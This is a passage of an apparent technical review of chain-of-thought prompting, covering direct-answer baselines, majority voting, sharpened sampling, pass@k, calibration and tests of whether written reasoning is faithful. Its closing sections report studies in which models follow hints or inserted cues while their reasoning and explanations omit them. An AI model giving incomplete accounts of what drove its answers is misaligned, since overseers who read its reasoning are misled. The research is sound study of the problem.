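### Direct answers that contain reasoning

The second effect distorts many recent comparisons. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline, nothing stopped the model from reasoning before it answered.

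They tested 29 open instruction-tuned models of up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered under three conditions:

- With chain of thought, the prompt included "Let's think step by step."
- For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
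- For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

Ariel and colleagues called a requested answer long if it exceeded 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across individual models. When the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long.

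Counting long answers overstates how often the models reasoned. In a sample checked by a language model, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500 contained a reasoning step. The other long answers mostly restated the question or added similar text. Almost no short answers contained a reasoning step.

Long answers to MATH-500 questions were correct 38.0% of the time. On those same questions, the models scored 17.7% when they had to answer at once and 46.9% with chain of thought. The baseline therefore already included much of the effect it was meant to measure.

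If long answers score like chain of thought and short ones like forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where *w* is the share of long answers. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 it gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. Since 79% of its requested answers were long, the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points.

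The formula also shows that the choice of baseline can reverse which of two models gains more. Suppose one model gains 40 points over forced answers, but 80% of its requested answers are long, while another gains 20 points and its requested answers are never long. Measured against requested answers, the first gains 8 points and the second 20. In the experiment, changing the baseline reversed the order in about one pair of models in five on each of the three benchmarks. Changing the prompt's layout and wording reversed far fewer pairs.

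Forced answers, where the start of the reply is written for the model, are also an imperfect baseline. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 50.7% with forced answers, even though it seldom wrote working in the requested ones. Starting the reply can evidently change more than whether a model reasons. The formula also failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where chain of thought added little and long answers were often just long names.

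In a further test relevant to document framing, Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before the real GSM8K question and still asked for the final answer alone. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The five examples therefore suppressed written working far better than an explicit ban, even though these models were trained to follow instructions. Part of the fall may reflect less padding rather than less reasoning. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the model was free to write at length, but raised it by 2.87 points when the answer was forced.

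### Who benefits from chain of thought now

The 2022 comparisons are less vulnerable to this problem than later ones. Wei and colleagues used answer-only examples as their baseline, and Kojima and colleagues wrote the answer phrase into the reply, which works much like forcing an answer. They were probably right that small models of the time gained little.

Large gains from chain of thought no longer generally require a very large model. The median model in the 29-model panel scored 25.9% on GSM8K when forced to answer directly and 92.1% with chain of thought. PaLM 540B, with at least 15 times as many parameters, had gone from 17.9% to 56.9%. The newer models' direct answers are only slightly better than PaLM's, so most of the improvement is in their answers with written steps. These models are instruction-tuned, and GSM8K has been public since 2021, so training on similar problems may account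 for some of the improvement.

Ariel and colleagues also retested the claims about size in eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation. The table shows the number of series in which the gain rose with size.

| Benchmark | Over requested answers | Over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

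On each benchmark, chain of thought lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight model series. The gain no longer always grows with model size, though it still commonly does on harder or more varied tasks.

Three newer Mistral models show the opposite pattern. They rarely wrote long requested answers on GSM8K, so the choice of baseline hardly affects their gains there. The figures use forced answers.

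| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, forced answer | GSM8K, chain of thought | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9 billion | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70.1 points | 59.4 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.9 billion | 29.4% | 95.1% | 65.7 points | 57.1 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.6 points | 46.5 points |

The smallest model gains the most because it is much less accurate than the largest without written steps but nearly as accurate with them. This matches the falling part of the curve that the computing view predicts. Three models are not enough to establish a trend, and the largest also has a different design, with only 41 billion parameters active at a time.

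Another recent claim is that chain-of-thought prompting is becoming less useful. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary, a 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that it helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but makes a negligible difference to reasoning models. The report compared this prompting with prompts that requested an answer and with questions that had no instruction about showing working.

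That comparison is useful for deciding whether to add the phrase to a prompt. Models that already reason without it, as reasoning models are designed to, gain little from the instruction. But the comparison understates how much the written steps contribute, especially in models that reason unprompted. For Qwen4-Max, the 2.7-point difference on MATH-500 measures the effect of adding the phrase, while the 16.0-point difference is closer to the effect of writing out the steps.

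### Which tasks benefit

The gain also depends on the kind of task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

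They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same division. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but by little or nothing on questions about common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. They also checked that direct answers came early in the replies on average, to guard against hidden reasoning in the baseline.

On MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. This measure is somewhat circular, because a reply with an equals sign usually contains a calculation. The result still suggests that written discussion without calculation added very little.

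Ariel and colleagues' retest supports the main finding. In BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained more than language tasks, by 14.5 points when the baseline was requested answers and by 18.2 points when it was forced answers, so this claim holds with either baseline.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out what the steps contribute. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan (for mathematics, a short Python program). It then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to a program that could run it.

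On many datasets and models, most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one, especially on problems with a lot of arithmetic. Running the plan in a conventional program usually worked better still. If the steps helped mainly by identifying the type of problem, the plan alone should have been enough. The result therefore favours the computing view, at least for mathematics and formal logic.

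## Sampling many solutions and taking the majority answer

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from greedy decoding, which gives one solution per question. But a base model assigns some probability to a huge number of solutions, and they do not all reach the same answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a way to use more of them. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

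1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample *N* replies at a temperature above zero, so that the solutions differ. For PaLM 540B, *N* was 40 and the temperature 0.7.
3. Read off the final answer of each reply and return the most common one.

One GSM8K question is how far Henry rode between his two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled reply, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples reached the correct answer, 25.

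### Why the likeliest text can have the wrong answer

Let *x* be the prompt, *r* a reasoning text and *a* an answer. The model's total probability for the answer is

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r, a | x)

The sum covers every reasoning text that could lead to *a*. Nobody can compute it in full, but the share of samples that end in *a* estimates its value at the sampling temperature. The majority answer is the one with the largest estimate.

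Greedy decoding follows one text, so it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns probability 0.10 to a single wrong solution for Henry's trip and 0.05 to each of eight different correct ones. The wrong solution is the most probable text, but the correct answer, 25, is more probable than the wrong one because its eight solutions add up to 0.40.

Searching for more probable text doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues tried beam search on UL2. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and returns the most probable one. UL2's accuracy on AQuA fell from 23.6% with one text to 19.3% with five and 16.1% with ten, while its accuracy on MultiArith barely changed. UL2 barely beats guessing on AQuA, so this is weak evidence, but a vote over ten ordinary samples was more accurate than beam search on both benchmarks.

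### When more samples help

As *N* grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. In two invented questions, 40% of samples are right. For the first question, four wrong answers get 15% each. For the second, one wrong answer gets 45%, and the remaining 15% are scattered over answers that appear only once. The table gives the approximate chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

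| Samples | Four wrong answers at 15% each | One wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 69% | 43% |
| 40 | 95% | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4% |

For the first question, the vote becomes reliable even though most samples are wrong. For the second, a few samples help slightly because the scattered answers stop winning the vote, but further samples make the vote increasingly likely to be wrong. Self-consistency therefore depends on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct solutions tend to agree with one another more than incorrect ones do.

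### Forty samples from PaLM

The hypothesis holds well enough on word problems for voting to produce large gains. The table compares greedy decoding with a vote over 40 samples for PaLM 540B, a base model. It includes SVAMP, a challenge set of arithmetic word problems. Kojima and colleagues report all the figures except those for worked examples on MultiArith, which come from Wang and colleagues.

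| Benchmark | Zero-shot cue, greedy | Zero-shot cue, vote | Worked examples, greedy | Worked examples, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.0% | 70.1% | 56.9% | 74.4% |
| SVAMP | 63.1% | 80.5% | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| AQuA | 36.1% | 46.5% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| MultiArith | 66.1% | 89.0% | 94.7% | 99.3% |

On GSM8K, worked examples beat the cue by 13.9 points under greedy decoding but by only 4.3 after voting. Much of their advantage therefore came from making a single reply more reliable. With the cue alone, PaLM probably gives more varied kinds of replies, but the correct answer is usually still the most common. Sampling may also yield correct answers to some questions for which greedy decoding produced only newlines.

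The SVAMP result suggests that single-reply tests can miss the benefit of writing out steps. PaLM scored 63.1% with a direct answer and the same with the cue under greedy decoding. Voting over replies with the cue then added 17.4 points. Kojima and colleagues did not vote over direct answers, but such votes seem to gain less. In Wang and Zhou's tests, a vote over ten samples without the cue helped PaLM-2 Large only a little.

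### What the vote depends on

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising up to 40 samples, but that five or ten brought most of the gain. A single random sample is often less accurate than greedy decoding. On AQuA, UL2 scored 19.7% with one sample, 23.6% with greedy decoding, 24.9% with five samples and 26.9% with 40. Changing the temperature or the number of candidate tokens to sample from made little difference to accuracy.

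Voting helped more when the variety came from sampling solutions than from reordering the worked examples. Taking one greedy reply for each of 40 example orders and voting among them raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting among 40 samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%. Voting also helped when random numbers replaced the correct ones in the examples' steps, raising LaMDA's score from 14.9% with greedy decoding to 23.4%.

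Weighting votes by the probability of each solution did not improve accuracy. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote over PaLM's samples scored 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of the whole solution lowered this to 59.9%, close to the greedy score of 56.5%. Sampling already favours probable solutions, so this weighting counts probability twice, and a few solutions, often short ones, can outweigh all the others. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights for length, the score was 74.1%, because PaLM's probabilities per token were nearly equal for right and wrong solutions.

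These results fit the description of a base model as a distribution over documents. On Reynolds and McDonell's account, many different writers might continue a prompt, and self-consistency in effect polls them. The model's best answer can emerge from the whole distribution even if no single document in it is reliable. Testing a base model on one greedily decoded text can therefore badly understate what it has learned.

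Two of the three explanations, document selection and computation, allow for separate solutions with different mistakes, which a vote can cancel. A model that fills in a fixed template should instead repeat the same mistake, and voting cannot help much if almost none of the samples use the right procedure. Something like this may happen when models join the last letters of four-word names after seeing two-word examples. Voting left LaMDA at 8.2% and UL2 at 0%, and raised PaLM only from 65.8% to 70.8%.

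### Sharpening the distribution

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work directly for essays or computer programs. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method that returns one text and needs no such comparison. They sample from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, in which the probability of each whole text is proportional to

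p(text)^α, with α > 1

They found that α = 4 worked best. A text that was twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature differs from raising the whole text's probability to the power α because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Here is a small example similar to theirs. Only one possible reply starts with A, and it has probability 0.40. Three start with B, each with probability 0.20. With α = 2, the A reply gets a weight of 0.16 and each B reply 0.04, so the sampled reply starts with A 57% of the time (0.16 / 0.28). At the matching temperature of 0.5, the first token has weights of 0.4² for A and 0.6² for B, so the reply starts with A only 31% of the time. Greedy decoding always chooses B and produces a reply half as probable as the A reply.

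If all three B texts gave the same answer, that answer would have 60% of the probability in the original distribution but only 43% in the sharpened one. Sharpening can therefore distort an answer's total probability across reasoning texts, which is what voting estimates. Sharpening helps when the most probable individual solutions tend to be correct.

Nobody can sample from the sharpened distribution exactly, because that would mean adding up the weights of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for such problems. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, returns to a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

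min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

where *q* is the probability of producing one version by rewriting the other. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. On typical problems, the whole process generates about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary reply.

The table compares this with ordinary sampling, low temperature and reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

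| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

Without further training, the two models came within four points of their reinforcement-learning versions on mathematics and beat them on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. But the comparison with ordinary sampling overstates the new method's importance. On MATH-500, low temperature alone produced 77% of the gain for the first model and 63% for the second. Karan and Du's main results also don't include a majority vote over nine ordinary samples, which would take about the same amount of computation.

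The choice of models limits how far the results generalize to base models. The Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on a lot of question-and-answer text, and the third "base model" in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is instruction-tuned.

On harder problems, the advantage over greedy decoding can disappear. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 30 AIME problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for greedy decoding and 9.58% for ordinary sampling. On 90 older AIME problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and below the 11.1% for greedy decoding. The share of replies without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so a method that selects for high-probability text will probably favour them.

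Other researchers have made sharpened sampling much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, where a solution could go in different directions. Rewriting from those points made sampling up to 12.6 times faster, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8% on MATH-500. This fits Wang and Zhou's finding that the first token often determines whether a reply contains any working.

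### How often a right answer appears at all

If a base model already gives some probability to correct solutions, reinforcement learning might only make those solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability *p*, then

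pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one sample per problem, the trained model averages 45%, against 15.5% for the base model. With 256 samples, the trained model solves only one of the two problems, while the base model solves both about 92% of the time.

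Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover on every mathematics benchmark they tried. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL), giving both the same prompt, which contained no examples. The RL models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

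The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies, as models that only continue text tend to do. They also wrote correct solutions to competition problems, which supports the selection view.

One objection to the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning adds no new ability is that the base model's correct answers may be lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result, although the AIME check is very small.

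Another objection is that when *k* is large, pass@k is nearly the same whether a model has a 1% or a 90% chance of solving a problem on each try. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of samples, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They reply that 128 or 1,024 samples is a realistic number. But a user who can't check answers can't pick out the one good sample in a hundred, and voting won't find it. Raising that chance to 90% is a real gain in ability by most standards.

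The evidence is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Only the mathematics tests start from base models; the programming tests start from instruction-tuned models or models trained on another model's reasoning. A test of whether the trained models' solutions were probable under the base model used only two problems. Training with 32 samples per problem instead of eight slightly improved pass@k, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained at a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, which changes the choice of problems as training proceeds. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, so the results can't show what training added to a system like the one that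 refuted the 3SUM hypothesis.

Karan and Du found the same crossover on MATH-500. Sharpened sampling improved single replies and kept the base model's coverage at large *k*. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested a variant that rewrites only at selected positions and found a less favourable trade-off. On 120 AIME problems, the variant's pass@16 was 24.2%, compared with 30.0% for ordinary sampling, while pass@1 stayed at about 10%.

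### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Wang and colleagues noticed that the more PaLM's samples agreed, the more likely the majority answer was to be correct. They suggested using agreement to estimate how certain the model is. For this estimate to be calibrated, the share of samples that agree should match the accuracy of the majority answer. For example, among questions on which 70% of the samples agree, the majority answer should be right 70% of the time.

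Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models might have this property without being trained for it. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would lower the model's average prediction error, so pretraining should remove the mismatch. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers would be distributed. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?", but for a long calculation the model would have to anticipate the result of steps it has not yet written.

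They tested this in over 650 experiments on base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put five examples in each prompt, took 50 samples per question, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even on GSM8K, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. When base models used chain of thought on mathematics, they were no longer well calibrated. Many instruction-tuned models were badly calibrated with any style of answer, usually because their samples gave the same answer too often.

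With chain of thought, base models were underconfident instead. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest share of the samples. Similarly, in the first invented question, the most common answer among 40 samples is right 95% of the time, although only about 40% of the samples give it. Agreement can therefore still rank questions by how likely the most common answer is to be right, as Wang and colleagues found, while greatly understating that likelihood.

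To test their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of training to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. The models that did this well were also better calibrated. This supports the computing view. If a model already had the answer and wrote steps only to match the style of a textbook, it should be able to predict its own conclusion. On mathematics with chain of thought, it usually can't do so until it has written the steps.

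### Rewriting the end of each solution

A vote fails when the most common answer is wrong, as in the second invented question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, May 2026) proposes cutting each solution off after three-quarters of its length, having the model write the rest again, and giving more weight to answers that appear both times.

Taking the majority answer works because correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones across samples. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, a correct answer reappeared 66.0% of the time and a wrong one 22.3%. Correct answers reappeared more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though the gap was only 7.4 points in one of them.

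Iwase and colleagues prove what this gains in the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer. Ordinary voting converges on the right answer only if more than half of the samples give it. If correct answers reappear at rate r_C and wrong ones at rate r_W, the weighted vote needs only a share above

r_W / (r_C + r_W)

which is about 25% at the rates just given. At those rates, the second invented question would also come out right if only repeated answers counted. The correct answer would get 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.26 of the possible votes, and its rival 0.45 × 0.223 = 0.10. Those rates are averages, however, and correct answers reappear less often on harder problems, where ordinary voting most needs help.

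In practice, the weighted vote's largest benefit was matching the best accuracy of ordinary voting with fewer tokens, by a median factor of 4.6 and a maximum of 21. It helped little when voting had little room to improve on single samples. Nemotron 3 30B, for example, solved 90.2% of the 2025 AIME problems with single samples and 96.7% with an ordinary vote.

The different rates suggest that the first three-quarters of a correct solution usually contains correct partial results, from which most continuations reach the same answer. A flawed solution may constrain its ending less. Iwase and colleagues tested only reasoning models, whose solutions are much longer than those PaLM wrote. A base model's short solutions may not be as stable.

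## Whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation

Iwase and colleagues cut solutions short to find out which answers to trust. The same method can test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it has written. If the model gives the same answer with half of its steps, or with none, the steps may only describe a result it already had.

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. Some tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps, others check whether the steps mention everything that influenced the answer, and the two kinds of test can give different results.

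A model's answer can depend on written steps that leave out something that influenced them. In an invented variation on the cafeteria problem, the cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6, so it ends up with 9. A note added to the prompt claims that a professor got 3. The model then writes that 23 − 20 = 3, that the 6 new apples are for the next day, and that the answer is 3. Without the sentence about the next day, it would have added the 6, so the answer depends on the steps. But the model wrote that sentence because of the note, which does not appear in the steps.

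For a question *q*, a note *h*, steps *s* and an answer *a*,

p(a | q, h) = Σ_s p(s | q, h) × p(a | q, h, s)

The note can change which steps the model writes (the first factor) or what the model answers after given steps (the second). In the apples case, the note changes only the first factor. Editing the steps shows how much the second factor depends on them, so it can't reveal whether the note influenced the answer by changing which steps the model wrote.

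### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran four tests of whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They prompted their main model, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, with "Let's think step by step" before it answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. Most of its chains of thought were three to six sentences long.

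For the first test, they cut each chain after every sentence, and also before the first one, and asked for the answer. In simplified form, their score is

dependence = 1 − (average share of cut chains that give the same answer as the full chain)

A score near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer before it wrote anything.

In the second test, a base model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the instruction-tuned model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The share with at least four is therefore 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

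| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Dependence, steps cut | Dependence, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
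| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing the steps changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the three sets of school science questions. These differences don't match the gains in accuracy. On LogiQA, chain of thought added only one point, yet the answers depended on the steps more than on any other benchmark except AQuA. The model was evidently using its steps there, but they changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as wrong answers to right ones.

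The scores for added mistakes are higher throughout, but some of the answers would probably have changed anyway. The model sampled a new continuation each time, and a new sample can reach a different answer even from unaltered text.

The other two tests looked for benefits of the chain that a reader couldn't see in its steps. The first replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy, consistent with Wei and colleagues' results. The second tested whether the exact wording carried hidden information. A language model that couldn't see the question reworded the first part of each chain, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every benchmark.

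Lanham and colleagues also mention the possibility that the style of the steps leads the model to imitate a more careful writer, which is essentially the document-selection view. They did not test it, saying that Wei and colleagues had already found evidence against it. Their paraphrasing test can't rule it out, because a reworded solution still reads like a careful writer's work.

### Model size and difficulty

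Lanham and colleagues also measured how often writing the steps changed the answer in models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The steps changed more answers for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the largest model on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more than for any other size on six. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from chain of thought.

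The researchers suspected that larger models could often answer without the steps. They tested this on addition problems, whose difficulty they controlled by choosing how many numbers to add and how long the numbers were. The steps changed fewer answers when the sums were easier at a fixed model size, and when the models were larger on a fixed kind of sum. Models therefore seem to depend less on the steps when a question is easy for them, as the computing view predicts.

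The comparison has two weaknesses. It covers a single family of proprietary models, as *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out. The measure also rises when a model guesses. A model that picked at random among five options, once without steps and once with them, would change its answer 80% of the time without using the steps.

### Altered steps in newer models

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) repeated the experiment with inserted errors on 13 much newer chat models. Each model was given the first part of a GSM8K solution, either correct or containing a false calculation, and had to finish it. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems for eight of the models.

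| Model | Correct start | Start with a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The two smallest models lost 58 and 56 points. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of the total away. The altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 to get 27. On another problem, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that 40 − 7 could not be 89, called it a typo and reached the right total.

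Aravindan and Kejriwal treat copying the error as a weakness, but in Lanham and colleagues' test it would count as a sign of faithfulness, because GPT-4o mini's answer followed from the preceding text, including the mistake. Recovering from the error also does not show that the written steps have no effect on the answer. Gemini wrote out the corrected calculation before it answered, so its answer may have depended on the new steps instead of the old ones.

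Other changes lowered scores much less. Adding irrelevant details to the solution lowered them by 0.4 points on average. Removing the later steps and prompting for the answer lowered them by 2.2 points, but the models could write the missing steps themselves, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in one example. The solutions also came from the benchmark, so the study tests how models use another writer's reasoning more than how they use their own.

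Reasoning models recover well from changes to their own chains of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata altered the chains of nine open reasoning models at five points and let each model continue. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated chain. On most of the 600 competition problems, the models still reached the right answer in more than half of eight attempts.

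Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. For example, after a paragraph about slavery appeared in its algebra, one model wrote that it should refocus on the two-digit number in the question. About 15% of sentences in unaltered chains expressed doubt. That share jumped after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing the steps while keeping their meaning was the most consistently harmful change. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%, and the models then continued in the same assertive style. Several wrote much shorter chains as a result, though two wrote chains more than three times as long as before. Paraphrasing had little effect in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their short chains contained little doubt.

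This looks like document framing in models with extensive further training, since a confident text makes a confident continuation more likely. A single word can also act as a cue. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated chain raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points when the change came early, but adding it after a wrong step or a false fact raised the rate by only about one point.

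The study used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models may often have had enough knowledge to repair the damage. Long chains also contain repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered one step at a time and found that a model could still recover the right answer from the other steps, even when the altered step was important. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the altered step.

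### Influences that the steps leave out

Researchers test what a chain omits by adding something to the prompt that affects the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put a bias into a few-shot prompt, for instance by making option A the answer to every example. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary of the results, the models' answers followed the bias, but the reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention it.

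In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, using hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor had indicated option A, and another was an answer hidden in false metadata. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. In one example, Claude changed its answer from D to C after the metadata indicated C, but its reasoning did not mention the metadata.

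Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by rewarding correct results on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning. The share of faithful chains of thought at first rose by 63% in relative terms on one evaluation and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

Chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found the opposite pattern with different cues. Replies that did not mention the cue were shorter than replies that did in 69% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the model. The length of a chain is therefore a poor guide to what it leaves out. Chua and Evans also found that reasoning models mentioned the cues more often than ordinary chat models, which rarely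 did, though the rates varied greatly between cues.

A model can fail to report an influence even when it is written in the model's own reasoning text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting remarks such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the reasoning. DeepSeek R1 normally included the expected item in 99.7% of its answers. That fell to 43.6% after remarks that gave plausible reasons and 26.4% after extreme ones. In accounting for its answers, R1 disclosed the influence in 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the extreme ones.

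### Reversed comparisons

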